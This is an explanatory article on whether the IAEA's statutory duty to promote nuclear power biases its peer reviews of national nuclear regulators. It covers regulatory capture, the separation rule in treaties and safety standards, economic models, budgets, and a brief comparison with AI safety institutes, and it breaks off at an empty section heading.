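# Promotional mandates of international bodies that review regulators

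## Promotional mandates, regulatory capture and the rule of separation

Some international organisations that review national regulators must also promote the technology those regulators oversee. The main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. Its founding treaty, the Statute, requires it to promote nuclear energy. Yet the IAEA advises governments to keep nuclear regulators separate from anyone who promotes nuclear energy, and at a government's request it sends a team of foreign officials to check whether the country's regulator meets that standard.

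A promotional mandate is a duty to expand the use of a technology or industry, set by a body's founding text or by a programme its members have assigned to it. A body that also has a duty of safety or oversight has a dual mandate. National governments have also given regulators dual mandates; the US Congress ended one such arrangement in 1974, when it split the Atomic Energy Commission. The IAEA differs from these regulators in that it assesses the national bodies that license reactors and licenses none itself.

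### The Statute of the IAEA

Article II of the IAEA's Statute, which sets out the Agency's objectives, does not use the word "safety". Under it, the Agency "shall seek to accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy" to the world's peace, health and prosperity, and must ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance serves no military purpose.

Safety first appears in Article III, which lists what the Agency "is authorized" to do. The list begins with encouraging research on atomic energy and its practical application, then supplying materials and equipment, including for electric power. The sixth item is establishing or adopting safety standards to protect health and reduce danger to people and property. These standards apply to the Agency's own operations and to operations that use materials, equipment or information it has supplied. They apply to a state's own nuclear activities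 only "at the request of a State". The IAEA reviews national regulators under that clause, so no state has to accept a review.

On a literal reading, promotion is an objective the Agency must pursue, while safety is a power it may use. This difference is easy to overstate, because much of the promotional work in Article III is also only a power. A defender of the Agency could also fairly argue that a technology with frequent accidents contributes little to health or prosperity, so safety would fall within Article II too.

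The safety standards contain a similar ambiguity. The cover of the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2010) gives the Agency's fundamental safety objective, to protect people and the environment from radiation, with the qualification that states should achieve this "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities or the conduct of activities". Any safety regime that permits an activity has to make some such allowance, so the qualification is poor evidence of bias. But it does mean that the standards assume the continued use of nuclear technology.

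The Statute also puts promotion and safety under the same management. A Director General heads the staff and answers to a Board of Governors. Under Article VI, the Board must include the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and the most advanced state in each listed region not represented among the ten. Countries with a large stake in nuclear technology therefore always have a say in both tasks. They also tend to have the most experienced regulators, which is a reason to include them.

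### Capture, independence and peer review

The concern about promoters overseeing regulators is part of a wider concern about regulatory capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), as quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, defines capture as occurring when regulation, in law or in application, consistently or repeatedly favours the regulated industry over the public interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

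Carpenter's shorter definition of capture, in ProMarket, leaves out the clause about intent. In this broader sense, capture is a regulator's steady tendency to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense, whatever the cause. The broader sense is better suited to promotional mandates. A regulator inside a ministry that wants more reactors may lean towards the industry because the minister does, even if no company has lobbied for it.

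Carpenter also suggests judging the public interest by the aims that legislators have written into statute. This works well enough for an agency with a single task, but it gives no clear answer for an agency with a dual mandate. Industry growth is then one of the statutory aims, so an official who puts growth before safety can claim to be following the law.

The US Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator of offshore oil drilling, is a familiar example of alleged capture. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010, the columnist Gerald O'Driscoll wrote that it had operated "as a rubber stamp for BP". Carpenter and Moss find such charges plausible, but warn that plausibility falls far short of proof and that few people test them. They illustrate this with an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind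 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator. Olney predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. Later writers have repeatedly cited the letter as evidence of capture, although it records only the prediction of a lawyer with a stake in the matter. Carpenter and Moss add that a rule that suits an industry may survive for other reasons, such as inertia, public support or a political system that makes any law hard to change. To establish capture, a reviewer would need to examine a series of decisions and rule out such explanations.

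Independence is easier to examine, and it is what nuclear reviews assess. Independence on paper is a regulator's legal freedom from promoters and industry, which depends, for instance, on who appoints its head and whether a minister can overrule it. Independence in practice is how the regulator decides. The two can differ. In 2007 Japan's nuclear regulator was attached to an energy agency that also promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) nevertheless judged the regulator "effectively independent" of that agency, and suggested that legislation could reflect this more clearly. It considered the regulator more independent in practice than on paper. The opposite also happens, when a regulator has every legal guarantee but cannot afford staff who can challenge the industry's engineers. Both kinds of independence remove some of the pressures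 that could produce capture, but neither rules it out.

The Japanese review was a peer review, in which officials from other states examine one state's regulator, usually in a mission organised by an international body. The reviewers cannot give orders. The IAEA describes its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), the programme that sends these missions, as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another. The United Kingdom, for example, hosted an IRRS mission in 2019 and a follow-up in January 2024. By the end of the follow-up, 19 of the 24 recommendations from 2019 were closed, according to the government's page *Nuclear and radiological safety*.

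Peer review can also take place at a meeting. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, each party writes a report on how it meets its obligations, the other parties send written questions, and groups of countries then discuss the reports in Vienna. The IAEA's brochure *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* calls this a "non-coercive peer review". How thorough it is depends on the parties. Their *Summary Report* (2026) counts 5,481 written questions before the April 2026 meeting, but 33 of the 98 parties asked none and 13 submitted no report. It also notes that the country groups used different evaluation methods.

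### The rule of separation

Article 8(2) of the Convention puts the rule of separation in treaty form. The article, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), obliges each party to take suitable steps to secure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". The last phrase covers the companies that run reactors as well as the ministries that want them built. However, the rule separates functions, so a government could argue that a regulator inside an energy ministry complies if the ministry's promoters have no hand in its decisions. The word "effective" leaves plenty of room to dispute whether that is so.

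The IAEA's older standard for national legal frameworks, GS-R-1 of 2000, was the yardstick for the 2007 mission to Japan, and the mission's report reprints the passage on regulatory independence. Paragraph 2.2(2) requires the regulator to be "effectively independent of organizations or bodies charged with the promotion of nuclear technologies" and of those responsible for nuclear facilities, so that it can reach judgements and enforce them "without pressure from interests that may conflict with safety". Paragraph 2.2(5) forbids states to give the regulator any other responsibility that could conflict with regulating safety, which rules out a regulator that also promotes nuclear technologies.

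GSR Part 1 replaced GS-R-1 in 2010 and was revised in 2016 as GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1), the version now in force. Its Requirement 4 requires the government to ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and has "functional separation" from entities whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence those decisions. This covers more bodies than GS-R-1 did, since it can apply to a finance ministry or a regional government as well as a promoter. But the headline requirement no longer singles out promotion, and reviewers now have to decide when influence becomes undue, a judgment on which two competent teams could disagree when reviewing the same ministry.

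| Text | Who must act | What the regulator must be separate from |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, Article 8(2) (1994) | Each party to the treaty | Bodies that promote or use nuclear energy |
| GS-R-1, paragraph 2.2(2) (2000) | States, through their laws and governments | Bodies that promote nuclear technologies or are responsible for facilities |
| GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1), Requirement 4 (2016) | The government | Entities that could unduly influence its safety decisions |

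The Convention binds its parties. The standards do not bind states in the same way, although a state that requests an IRRS mission agrees to have its regulator measured against them. All three texts are addressed to states, and none applies to the IAEA as a reviewer. Article 30 does open the Convention to regional organisations formed by sovereign states, and the European Atomic Energy Community has joined. The IAEA is not a party but serves as the secretariat, preparing meetings and passing on documents under Article 28, and its Director General is the depositary.

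There is one partial exception. Because the Statute applies the safety standards to the Agency's own operations, the IAEA has an internal regulator, a member of its own staff, for the radiation work in its laboratories. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024) reported that the Agency submitted this arrangement to a peer review in autumn 2024. The IAEA's account of the findings includes advice that it consider formalising the arrangements that keep the regulator independent. The Agency can evidently apply its standards to itself, but the review concerned the safety of its laboratories and had no bearing on whether a body with a duty to promote should judge national regulators.

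So the IAEA breaks no rule by both promoting nuclear energy and reviewing regulators. The objection to its dual mandate rests on an analogy. If pressure from promoters can distort a regulator's decisions, it might also distort a reviewer's findings. The analogy is imperfect because a reviewer doesn't grant licences and a government can ignore its recommendations.

### Regulators and AI institutes

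The same objection could arise over artificial intelligence, where at least two existing bodies might plausibly review national authorities in future. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that compares its members' policies and has issued principles for AI. The first article of its founding convention of 14 December 1960 commits it to promoting economic growth (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2003).

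The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) brings together government bodies that test advanced AI models or study their risks. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

Most of the Network's members are not regulators. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, examined the institutes that Britain, the United States and Japan had set up by early 2024. They found that these were technical government bodies that mainly did safety evaluations, which test what a model can do in areas such as cyberattacks or biological misuse. The institutes also did research and contributed to standards, but none had regulatory powers. Among comparable bodies, only the European Union's AI Office was a regulator, so the idea of capture applies to it in the ordinary sense.

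The Convention on Nuclear Safety defines a regulatory body by its legal authority to grant licences and to regulate a plant from siting to decommissioning. An AI institute without such authority cannot license a dangerous model, because nobody needs its permission. It can, however, choose undemanding tests, soften a finding or leave it unpublished, and ministers who rely on its advice may never know. Capture of such an institute therefore means capture of a tester or an adviser. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture, which covers this case because it includes the influence of special interests on state intervention "in any of its forms".

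It is uncertain how likely this is. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes' close relations with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. Some closeness is hard to avoid, because testers need a developer's cooperation to examine a model before its release. They may then hesitate to publish anything that could lose them access to the next one. *Law Proofing the Future* lists conditions that make AI prone to capture, including rapid innovation and the fact that companies know far more than the officials who oversee them. Those conditions affect testers as much as regulators. However, the paper is mainly about the risk that new legislation will give companies something to capture. Companies have less to gain from influencing an institute that writes no rules, though they would still benefit from a favourable test result from a government laboratory.

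## How a duty to promote could bias a judgement on independence

Critics often say that the IAEA's dual mandate gives it a conflict of interest, and they tend to leave the argument there. To show that the conflict biases reviews of regulators, they would need something like these four premises:

1. The reviewing body has a promotional mandate, and the people who run it gain in budget, standing or career when use of the technology expands.
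2. A finding that a country's regulator lacks independence can slow the expansion, for instance by delaying a first reactor or alarming the public.
3. People lean towards judgements that benefit them, knowingly or otherwise, unless something restrains them.
4. The review procedure does not restrain them enough.

The conclusion is that such a body will judge independence more leniently than a similar body with no duty to promote.

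The conclusion is a comparison, so one lenient review cannot establish it. Any organisation that needs a government's invitation has a reason to be polite to its host. Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, recounts that after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, powerful states defeated a proposal that countries formally commit to hosting safety reviews. An organisation with no interest in promoting reactors would probably have met the same resistance, and might have written equally cautious reports.

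Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst, also gives some support to the second premise. Governments whose companies sell reactors routinely urge newcomer countries to host IAEA reviews before they finish their first plant. Hibbs suggests that if a country refuses, its people may conclude that it has something to hide. A review that goes well therefore helps win public acceptance for a plant, and one that goes badly could presumably delay it.

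The first premise requires evidence beyond the Statute, since an organisation can neglect a duty. *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay, 2012), the most thorough independent study of the Agency, offers mixed evidence. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, said in 2009 that he never preached on behalf of nuclear energy. In the same year, the Agency's Nuclear Energy Department claimed on its website that 60 countries were considering nuclear power. Findlay found serious intentions in about half that number, and he suspects that the department had counted every country that had ever asked it for information. But a different department, Nuclear Safety and Security, organises the reviews of regulators, so the Nuclear Energy Department's enthusiasm matters to the argument only if it influences that department.

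### Three versions of the criticism

Critics have made at least three claims about the effect of the duty to promote. It might change the Agency's verdicts, it might change which questions the Agency asks, or it might damage public trust in the Agency's work without changing the work itself.

Yuli Andreyev, a veteran of the Chernobyl clean-up, made the bluntest version of the claim about verdicts a few days after the Fukushima accident began. The Moscow Times (2011) quotes him as saying that any organisation that depends on the nuclear industry, as he believed the IAEA did, "cannot perform properly" and "always will try to hide the reality". He was criticising the Agency's safety standards and its emergency team. An opinion article in Common Dreams (2012) is more relevant to regulators. It argues that regulatory capture is the pattern among nuclear agencies "right up to the International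 Atomic Energy Agency", and attributes this to the dual mandate. Its evidence is mostly about individuals such as Morris Rosen, for many years the Agency's second-in-command, who had worked for General Electric's nuclear division and after Chernobyl called nuclear power "a rather benign industrial enterprise". Such careers suggest that the Agency's leaders liked nuclear power, which few people would dispute, but the article does not identify a finding about a regulator that their sympathies altered.

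A duty to promote could also have a subtler effect, on which questions reviewers ask. The best example comes from Greenpeace, which campaigns against nuclear power. In May 2015 the IAEA circulated a 238-page summary report on the Fukushima accident. In Greenpeace's response, *The IAEA Fukushima Daiichi Accident Summary Report*, Vande Putte, Ulrich and Burnie (2015) accept that the IAEA's report was "justifiably critical" of the plant's owner, Tepco, and of the regulator at the time of the accident. They object that it did not mention what they saw as flaws in the earthquake rules of the new regulator, which was then deciding whether reactors could restart. Such an omission could make a report misleading even if every criticism in it were correct. Criticising a regulator that Japan had already abolished would do little to hinder the promotion of nuclear power, whereas criticising its successor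 might have delayed the restarts.

That pattern fits the charge of bias, but the report was about an accident in 2011, and its writers may have thought the new rules lay outside their subject. The alleged flaws are also Greenpeace's own assessment. In a statement republished by TRANSCEND, Greenpeace concludes that the Agency "serves only the interests of the nuclear industry", which goes much further than the analysis supports.

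Critics who are concerned with trust don't need to prove that a judgement was biased. Bellona (2013), an environmental organisation, responded to the IAEA's praise for the Fukushima clean-up by asking "who cares what the IAEA has to say" about nuclear safety, and compared the Agency to a gun manufacturer vouching for guns. The article also accuses the Agency of bias, but its question would matter even if the praise were deserved, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether it is. The US Atomic Energy Commission is a precedent. Its successor, the NRC, holds that the priority the commission gave to its military and promotional duties "gradually damaged the agency's credibility" as a regulator.

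Losing trust would seriously harm reviews of regulators, because reviewers cannot give orders and their reports have influence only if ministers, journalists and the public believe them. But suspicion can be unfair, and evidence that people distrust the Agency does not prove that its reviews are wrong.

Findlay supplied one of the best phrases for these claims when he described the Agency's "statutory schizophrenia" as both promoter and regulator, but he does not argue for any of them. He names a conflict of interest among its staff as a possible result, although he adds that this "fortunately has not eventuated". He cites David Fischer, who wrote in a 1997 history of the Agency that its staff had not tempered their approach to safety out of concern for the industry. Fischer knew the organisation well, but the Agency commissioned his history, so his assurance should not carry much weight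 by itself.

Findlay's own reasons are stronger. The Agency keeps promotion and safety in separate departments, and governments rather than companies control it. He also thinks its long technical guides for newcomers have deterred some countries from nuclear power altogether. Hibbs, who is also sceptical of a "fundamental conflict", describes the head of an East African delegation who arrived at a four-day IAEA seminar in 2006 hoping for a reactor in ten years and left thinking that his country would need thirty. Both accounts suggest that the Agency promotes nuclear power with some restraint, but neither shows how it behaves when it has to grade a regulator.

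### Weapons inspections and health research

Many critics of the IAEA's dual mandate are writing about its safeguards, the inspections that check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, rather than about its reviews of regulators. A typical example is CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power*, in which Linda Pentz Gunter of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear argues that civil nuclear programmes give countries the materials and skills to make bombs, so by promoting them the Agency spreads the danger it is supposed to police. This objection is to the technology itself and would hold even if every inspector were fair, so it gives no reason to expect a lenient review of a regulator.

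Historians have also concentrated on weapons. Elisabeth Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), the main independent history of the Agency, argues that the dual mandate contributed to the Agency's success because countries joined to get nuclear technology and accepted inspections in return. In a roundtable on Roehrlich's history (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024, *Roundtable Review 15-24*), the historian Toshihiro Higuchi points out that the book says relatively little about the Agency's "other dual mandate", promotion and safety. Another contributor, Akira Kurosaki, observes that Roehrlich measures success by the Agency's legitimacy and acceptance, and leaves aside how much the Agency did to stop the spread of weapons.

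Roehrlich's argument might still partly apply to regulators. A country may be more willing to invite a review from a body that also helps it with nuclear technology, and a body that offers no such help might review fewer regulators. But an organisation that gains access by being helpful has a reason to avoid findings that would make it unwelcome, so offering help could lead to more reviews while making them less critical.

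The historians' clearest evidence on safety concerns trust in the Agency. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the Agency tried to reassure the public about reactors and radiation, and critics accused it of a pro-nuclear bias. According to Higuchi's summary of the book, the reaction eventually forced the Agency to make its promotional work less visible to the public.

Other critics focus on health research. Gunter, in *A spy in Vienna*, alleges that the IAEA "effectively has a gag order" on the World Health Organization (WHO) where radiation is concerned. Independent Australia traces the problem to an agreement of 28 May 1959 between the two bodies. The agreement requires each organisation to consult the other before starting work in which the other has a substantial interest, and to try to settle the matter by mutual agreement. It also preserves the WHO's right to carry out health research.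 These terms do not impose a gag, although consultation could still have discouraged particular studies in practice.

A dispute about health is relevant to reviews because it shows how hard it is to detect promotional bias in a choice of words. In its 2015 report on Fukushima, the IAEA expected no "discernible" increase in radiation-related illness. Vande Putte and colleagues multiplied an estimated total radiation dose to Japan's population over 80 years, 48,000 person-sieverts, by a 10 per cent risk of fatal cancer per person-sievert, and arrived at 4,800 deaths. That risk factor is on the high side. The two statements could both be true, because a few thousand deaths over 80 years would be difficult to distinguish from other cancer deaths in Japan. The IAEA's wording is more reassuring, but the Agency took it from the UN's scientific committee on radiation, which has no duty to promote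 nuclear power. Reassuring language is therefore weak evidence of a promotional motive unless a body without that motive would have written something different.

### What theories of organisations predict

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) sets out the standard economic model of a person or agency with several jobs. In a simple case, the agent divides effort between two tasks, and the burden on the agent depends only on the total effort. The agent will work on both tasks only if each earns the same reward per unit of effort. Otherwise, all the effort goes to the task with the higher reward.

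When an employer can measure only one of two tasks, strong rewards for that task draw effort away from the other. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of teachers who are paid by test scores and neglect their pupils' curiosity. If an employee will do some work without a bonus, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary. The employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable ones to another.

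For the IAEA, promotion looks like the easier task to measure. Findlay cites a senior official's estimate in 2009 that the Agency would assist 38 national and six regional nuclear programmes over the next two years, three times as many as before. Nobody can count correct judgements about independence this way, and a mistaken one may not come to light for decades. But the Agency can easily count review missions, so under the model it might carry out plenty of them and put too little effort into each. This could produce leniency by accident, since a team without time to investigate is likely to accept the regulator's account of itself.

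Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole's *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (1999) considers officials who work for their reputations rather than for bonuses. Observers judge an official's ability from results, which also depend on effort and luck. In their model, adding tasks can make results a poorer guide to ability, which weakens the official's incentive to work hard. An unclear mission weakens it further, because observers do not know which task the official was trying to do. The head of a body with a dual mandate could answer complaints about either safety or the industry's growth by pointing to the other.

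Both models support separating promotion from review, but they predict that reviewers will neglect the review, not that they will favour the regulator. A neglected review could also be unfairly harsh. Reviewers would lean consistently towards leniency only if an adverse finding harmed them in a way that a favourable one did not. Christopher Carrigan, a political scientist, has tested whether American agencies with competing mandates perform worse, but worse performance could result from neglect as much as from bias.

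Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods argue in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009) that the capture of international bodies is most likely when officials make rules in closed forums and the people who would gain from stricter rules lack the information or organisation to demand them. A review of a nuclear regulator partly fits this, because it consists largely of discussions among officials, and the people living near the reactors have little part in it.

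Findlay gives a reason to doubt that companies could take advantage of this. Diplomats dominate the Agency's governing bodies, and the industry's views reach it mainly through governments. He even regrets how distant the Agency is from the industry on safety. This is a good reply to Andreyev, who thought the Agency too close to the companies that build and run plants. It is less convincing against the four premises, because governments also own reactors, sell them and plan to build them, so they can want a favourable review even if no company asks for one.

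### Why a promoter might be strict

The main reply to the critique is that an accident would hurt a promoter of nuclear power more than a critical report would. Findlay calls it a truism that "a nuclear accident somewhere is a nuclear accident everywhere". By his count, about 30 countries without nuclear power had serious plans to acquire it before Fukushima, and fewer than a dozen did a year afterwards. Cost may have ended some of those plans anyway, but the accident clearly set promotion back a long way.

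The Agency's leaders have acted as though they understood this. Nuclear News' *Director general to set out post-Fukushima action plan* (2011) describes Yukiya Amano, then Director General, pressing countries to put new safety measures into practice. *Bombs, Atoms, Gandhi*, from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, quotes his successor, Rafael Grossi, as saying that an independent regulator is "extremely important" because it "speaks truth to power". But praising independence in general is easy, and a harder test is whether the Agency will tell a particular government that its regulator is not independent.

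Suppose an adverse verdict on a regulator harms promotion by an amount b, perhaps because it delays a reactor, but also leads to reforms that lower the probability of a serious accident by d. If an accident would harm promotion by L, a lenient verdict avoids the harm b but adds an expected harm of d × L. Leniency therefore serves promotion better whenever b is greater than d × L.

Let b be 1 and L be 50, so that an accident does 50 times as much damage to promotion as an adverse verdict. If the verdict would lower the probability of an accident by one percentage point (d = 0.01), the expected loss from leniency is 0.5, and the promoter does better to be lenient. If it would lower the probability by four points (d = 0.04), the expected loss is 2, and the promoter does better to be strict. The break-even point is d = 0.02. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured b or L for the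 IAEA.

| Case, with b = 1 | d as the official sees it | L as the official sees it | d × L | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict has a small effect | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Verdict has a larger effect | 0.04 | 50 | 2 | No |
| Larger effect, but the official counts only a quarter of the period | 0.01 | 50 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Larger effect, but the official expects others to take most of the blame | 0.04 | 20 | 0.8 | Yes |

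d is probably often small, for two reasons. First, a government can ignore an IAEA review. If reforms would lower the risk by 0.04 but the government has only a one in four chance of adopting them, d falls to 0.01. Second, a review cannot remove more risk than already exists. If a country's reactors have a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident over the period in question, d cannot exceed 0.01, and strictness is worthwhile only if L is above 100. L may well be above 100, given how much Fukushima harmed the industry, but the reply then depends on L being very large.

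Officials act on these quantities as they perceive them, and short tenures make d look smaller. If the four-point reduction is spread evenly over 20 years, an official who expects to leave after five will be in the job for only one point of it. The loss from an adverse verdict, by contrast, is immediate. In *The Echo Chamber*, a chapter on Fukushima for Greenpeace, Gundersen quotes the writer Marc Gerstein on leaders who will risk many lives to avoid "an otherwise certain loss to themselves". Gundersen applies this to Tepco and its regulators, but the same temptation could affect a reviewer.

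It probably applies less to the Agency's most senior staff. Hans Blix led the IAEA for 16 years and ElBaradei for 12, which is long enough to live with some of the consequences. Visiting reviewers go home when the mission ends, so as reviewers they have less to lose from a later accident, but also less to gain from the host's new reactors.

Disputed blame has a similar effect on L. After an accident, promoters can limit the damage by blaming something that other countries do not share. The chairman of the Japanese parliament's inquiry wrote that Fukushima was a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed features of Japanese culture, as Common Dreams reports. Greenpeace maintained that the earthquake might have damaged the reactors before the tsunami arrived, whereas the IAEA reported that the plant had sufficient safety margins against earthquakes. *Lessons From Fukushima* compares four investigations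 of the accident. When the operator, the regulator, the ministry and the tsunami can all be blamed, a foreign review team is unlikely to be blamed first. The IAEA (2007) had reviewed Japan's regulator four years before the accident. An official who expects most of the blame to fall elsewhere may act as though L were 20 rather than 50, which is enough to reverse the result in the example. That expectation could be wrong, since countries far from Japan gave up their nuclear plans despite the talk of Japanese causes.

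The reply therefore shows that a promoter has good reason to be strict if it is far-sighted and expects its advice to be followed, but the IAEA's staff may not meet both conditions in every review.

In *Conflict of interest yes please*, Devanney defends dual mandates. He argues that somebody has to balance the benefits of cheap power against the risk of accidents, and that a regulator told to consider only safety will stop anything from being built. He concludes that the United States, France and Japan "had it right the first time", when they combined regulation with promotion. Even if this argument holds for licensing reactors, it is a poor defence of promotional reviewers. A review of independence checks whether a regulator meets a standard that states have already agreed, which does not require weighing the price of electricity. A reviewer who shared Devanney's opinion would have a reason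 to pass a regulator that does not meet the standard.

### Where promotion could enter a review

If promotion affects reviews, it has to do so through particular decisions. This could happen at five stages: the scope of the review, the choice of reviewers, the standard, the wording of findings, and publication with follow-up.

Scope means the questions reviewers ask and the facilities and organisations they cover. The cover page of the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Report to India* (2015) lists nuclear power plants as the only facilities in the mission's scope. A narrow scope can be a sensible way to use two weeks, but it can also keep a team away from the ministry that controls the regulator's budget, so that the report is accurate but omits the main problem. The claim that a duty to promote changes the questions would apply most directly to scope.

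A promoter that chooses the leader and members of a review team could favour candidates with a reputation for tact, or officials whose own regulator has weaknesses similar to those of the one under review. The leader of the mission to India came from Canada and the deputy leader from the United Kingdom. Both countries have nuclear industries, but so do most countries with people qualified to judge a nuclear regulator.

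Reviewers measure the regulator against the IAEA's own safety standards. The duty to promote could influence these standards while states are negotiating them, long before a review mission begins. Reviewers could then apply a weak rule honestly, and comparing their report with the standards would not reveal the bias in the standards themselves.

A review team can soften a finding through its grade as well as its language. In an IRRS report, a recommendation marks a shortfall against the standard and a suggestion marks an optional improvement, so a team can weaken a criticism by making it a suggestion. It can do this selectively, for the criticisms most likely to hinder promotion. Telling a regulator to improve its record-keeping hardly affects promotion, but moving a regulator out of the energy ministry may require a new law and a public argument. A report can therefore contain many recommendations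 and still be lenient on independence.

Publication and follow-up cover whether and when the report becomes public, and whether anyone returns to check what the government did about it. A severe finding that stays in a ministry's files does little harm to promotion, but it also puts little pressure on the government. If a follow-up mission comes too late, or records a promise to legislate as a law, the regulator can remain as dependent as before.

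## How the IAEA promotes nuclear power and how it reviews a regulator

Most of the IAEA's promotion of nuclear power today is technical help for governments that want reactors. Its Department of Nuclear Energy advises countries considering a first plant, helps others keep old plants running, and supports work on small modular reactors (SMRs), which developers hope to build in series from standard designs. The department also helps countries manage radioactive waste and dismantle closed plants. Countries need that help even if they never build another reactor, so not everything the department does is promotion.

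Some of the work is plainly promotional, though. Through its Atoms4NetZero initiative, the Agency helps interested governments assess the potential of nuclear power and fit it into their energy strategies. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) cites two recent events as having strengthened the case for nuclear power. The 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai included nuclear energy in its review of global progress, and the Agency and the Belgian government held the first Nuclear Energy Summit in Brussels in 2024.

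In April 2025 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, met the presidents of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank in Washington to discuss financing nuclear projects. The World Bank did not lend for new reactors at the time. Grossi said that financing nuclear power would bring such banks closer to a "new global consensus" reached in Dubai (IAEA, 2025). On the same trip he met the chairman of the US nuclear regulator and told another audience that the Agency was helping newcomers to get safety right. Grossi could hardly claim, as ElBaradei did, never to have preached for nuclear energy, although the Statute does require him to enlarge its use.

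In October 2026 the Agency held a ministerial conference on nuclear power in the Republic of Korea. Ministers discussed how nuclear power could meet growing demand for energy and support climate goals, and one panel dealt with regulation. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, asked there for "proportionate and timely" regulation and for regulators to rely more on assessments by others they trust. Its head, Sama Bilbao y León, said the industry did not want lower safety standards. A regulator could grant these requests without giving up its independence, but they imply that speed of construction is one measure of good regulation. A reviewer who adopted that measure might be reluctant to criticise a regulator that approves plants quickly.

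### Two departments under one Director General

The separate departments that Findlay cited in the Agency's defence still exist. The Department of Nuclear Safety and Security has its own Deputy Director General, but the Agency's January 2025 organisation chart shows both departments under Grossi.

The same governments also pay for both. Their compulsory contributions fund most of the regular budget, and the Agency seeks further money for work this budget does not cover. For 2026 the regular budget provides €47.7 million for nuclear power, the fuel cycle and nuclear science, and €42.8 million for safety and security. Each is about a tenth of the Agency's operating budget. The €47.7 million covers more than the Department of Nuclear Energy. It includes €10.0 million for nuclear science, some of which supports a physics institute in Trieste. The budget lines that match the department's three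 divisions total €33.3 million.

| Planned spending in 2026, € million | Regular budget | Extra funds sought | Technical cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, fuel cycle and science | 47.7 | 22.9 | 19.3 | 91.3 |
| Of which: nuclear power | 11.0 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 24.6 |
| Safety and security | 42.8 | 61.3 | 34.1 | 139.1 |
| Of which: safety of nuclear installations | 12.2 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 28.4 |
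| Of which: nuclear security | 7.3 | 43.0 | 0 | 50.3 |

The totals for the two main programmes include small sums for capital investment. Safety and security is the larger programme, but more than a third of its total is for nuclear security, which protects nuclear material from terrorists and smugglers. Without nuclear security, the two programmes are about the same size. The budget therefore provides no evidence that promotion leaves safety short of money.

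The two programmes probably have similar staffing too. The whole Agency has the equivalent of 1,405 full-time professional staff and 869 support staff, and spends 74 per cent of its operating budget on pay. If both programmes spend that share of their regular budgets on pay, the first spends about €35 million a year on it and the second about €32 million.

The budget also helps test the premise that the people who run the Agency gain when nuclear power expands. Interest in nuclear power is rising, and in his foreword to the budget Grossi expects governments' commitments to triple nuclear capacity to bring the Agency more work. Yet each programme receives the same amount from the regular budget in 2026 as in 2025, with no allowance for inflation. G-77 and China (2026), which speaks for developing countries at the Agency, noted that the draft budget for 2027 continues the freeze. So the revival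 has not yet increased either department's regular income. It may still help them raise voluntary funds, and the Agency hopes to attract private money and "non-traditional donors". A reactor company that paid for safety reviews would create a more direct conflict of interest than anything in the Statute.

The departments are also less separate than the chart suggests. They jointly maintain a platform on SMRs and work together on the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, which among other things develops ways for regulators to collaborate in reviewing new designs. In October 2024 they held a conference on the conditions for the "accelerated safe and secure development and deployment" of SMRs, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025), an annual report by the Director General. Some cooperation is sensible, because reactor developers should hear early from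 people who know the safety rules. But it means that the department that reviews regulators also works towards the spread of new reactors, which weakens Findlay's defence.

Another conflict arises inside the safety department. The subprogramme that covers IRRS missions to countries with nuclear plants, or plans for them, also trains regulators and helps newcomers build their regulatory systems. It has €3.9 million from the regular budget in 2026. Its official objective is to support frameworks that are "effective, independent and sustainable". But officials who have spent years helping to set up a regulator may be reluctant to conclude that it is not independent, even if they have no interest in selling reactors.

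The Agency judges this subprogramme's reviews by the number of IRRS missions and the percentage of recommendations and suggestions that hosts have addressed. Both are easily counted results of the kind Holmström and Milgrom warn about, and neither measures whether a finding was correct. The second could also give a team a slight reason to ask for changes that the host can make easily, which rarely include moving a regulator out of a ministry.

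### The request, the scope and the self-assessment

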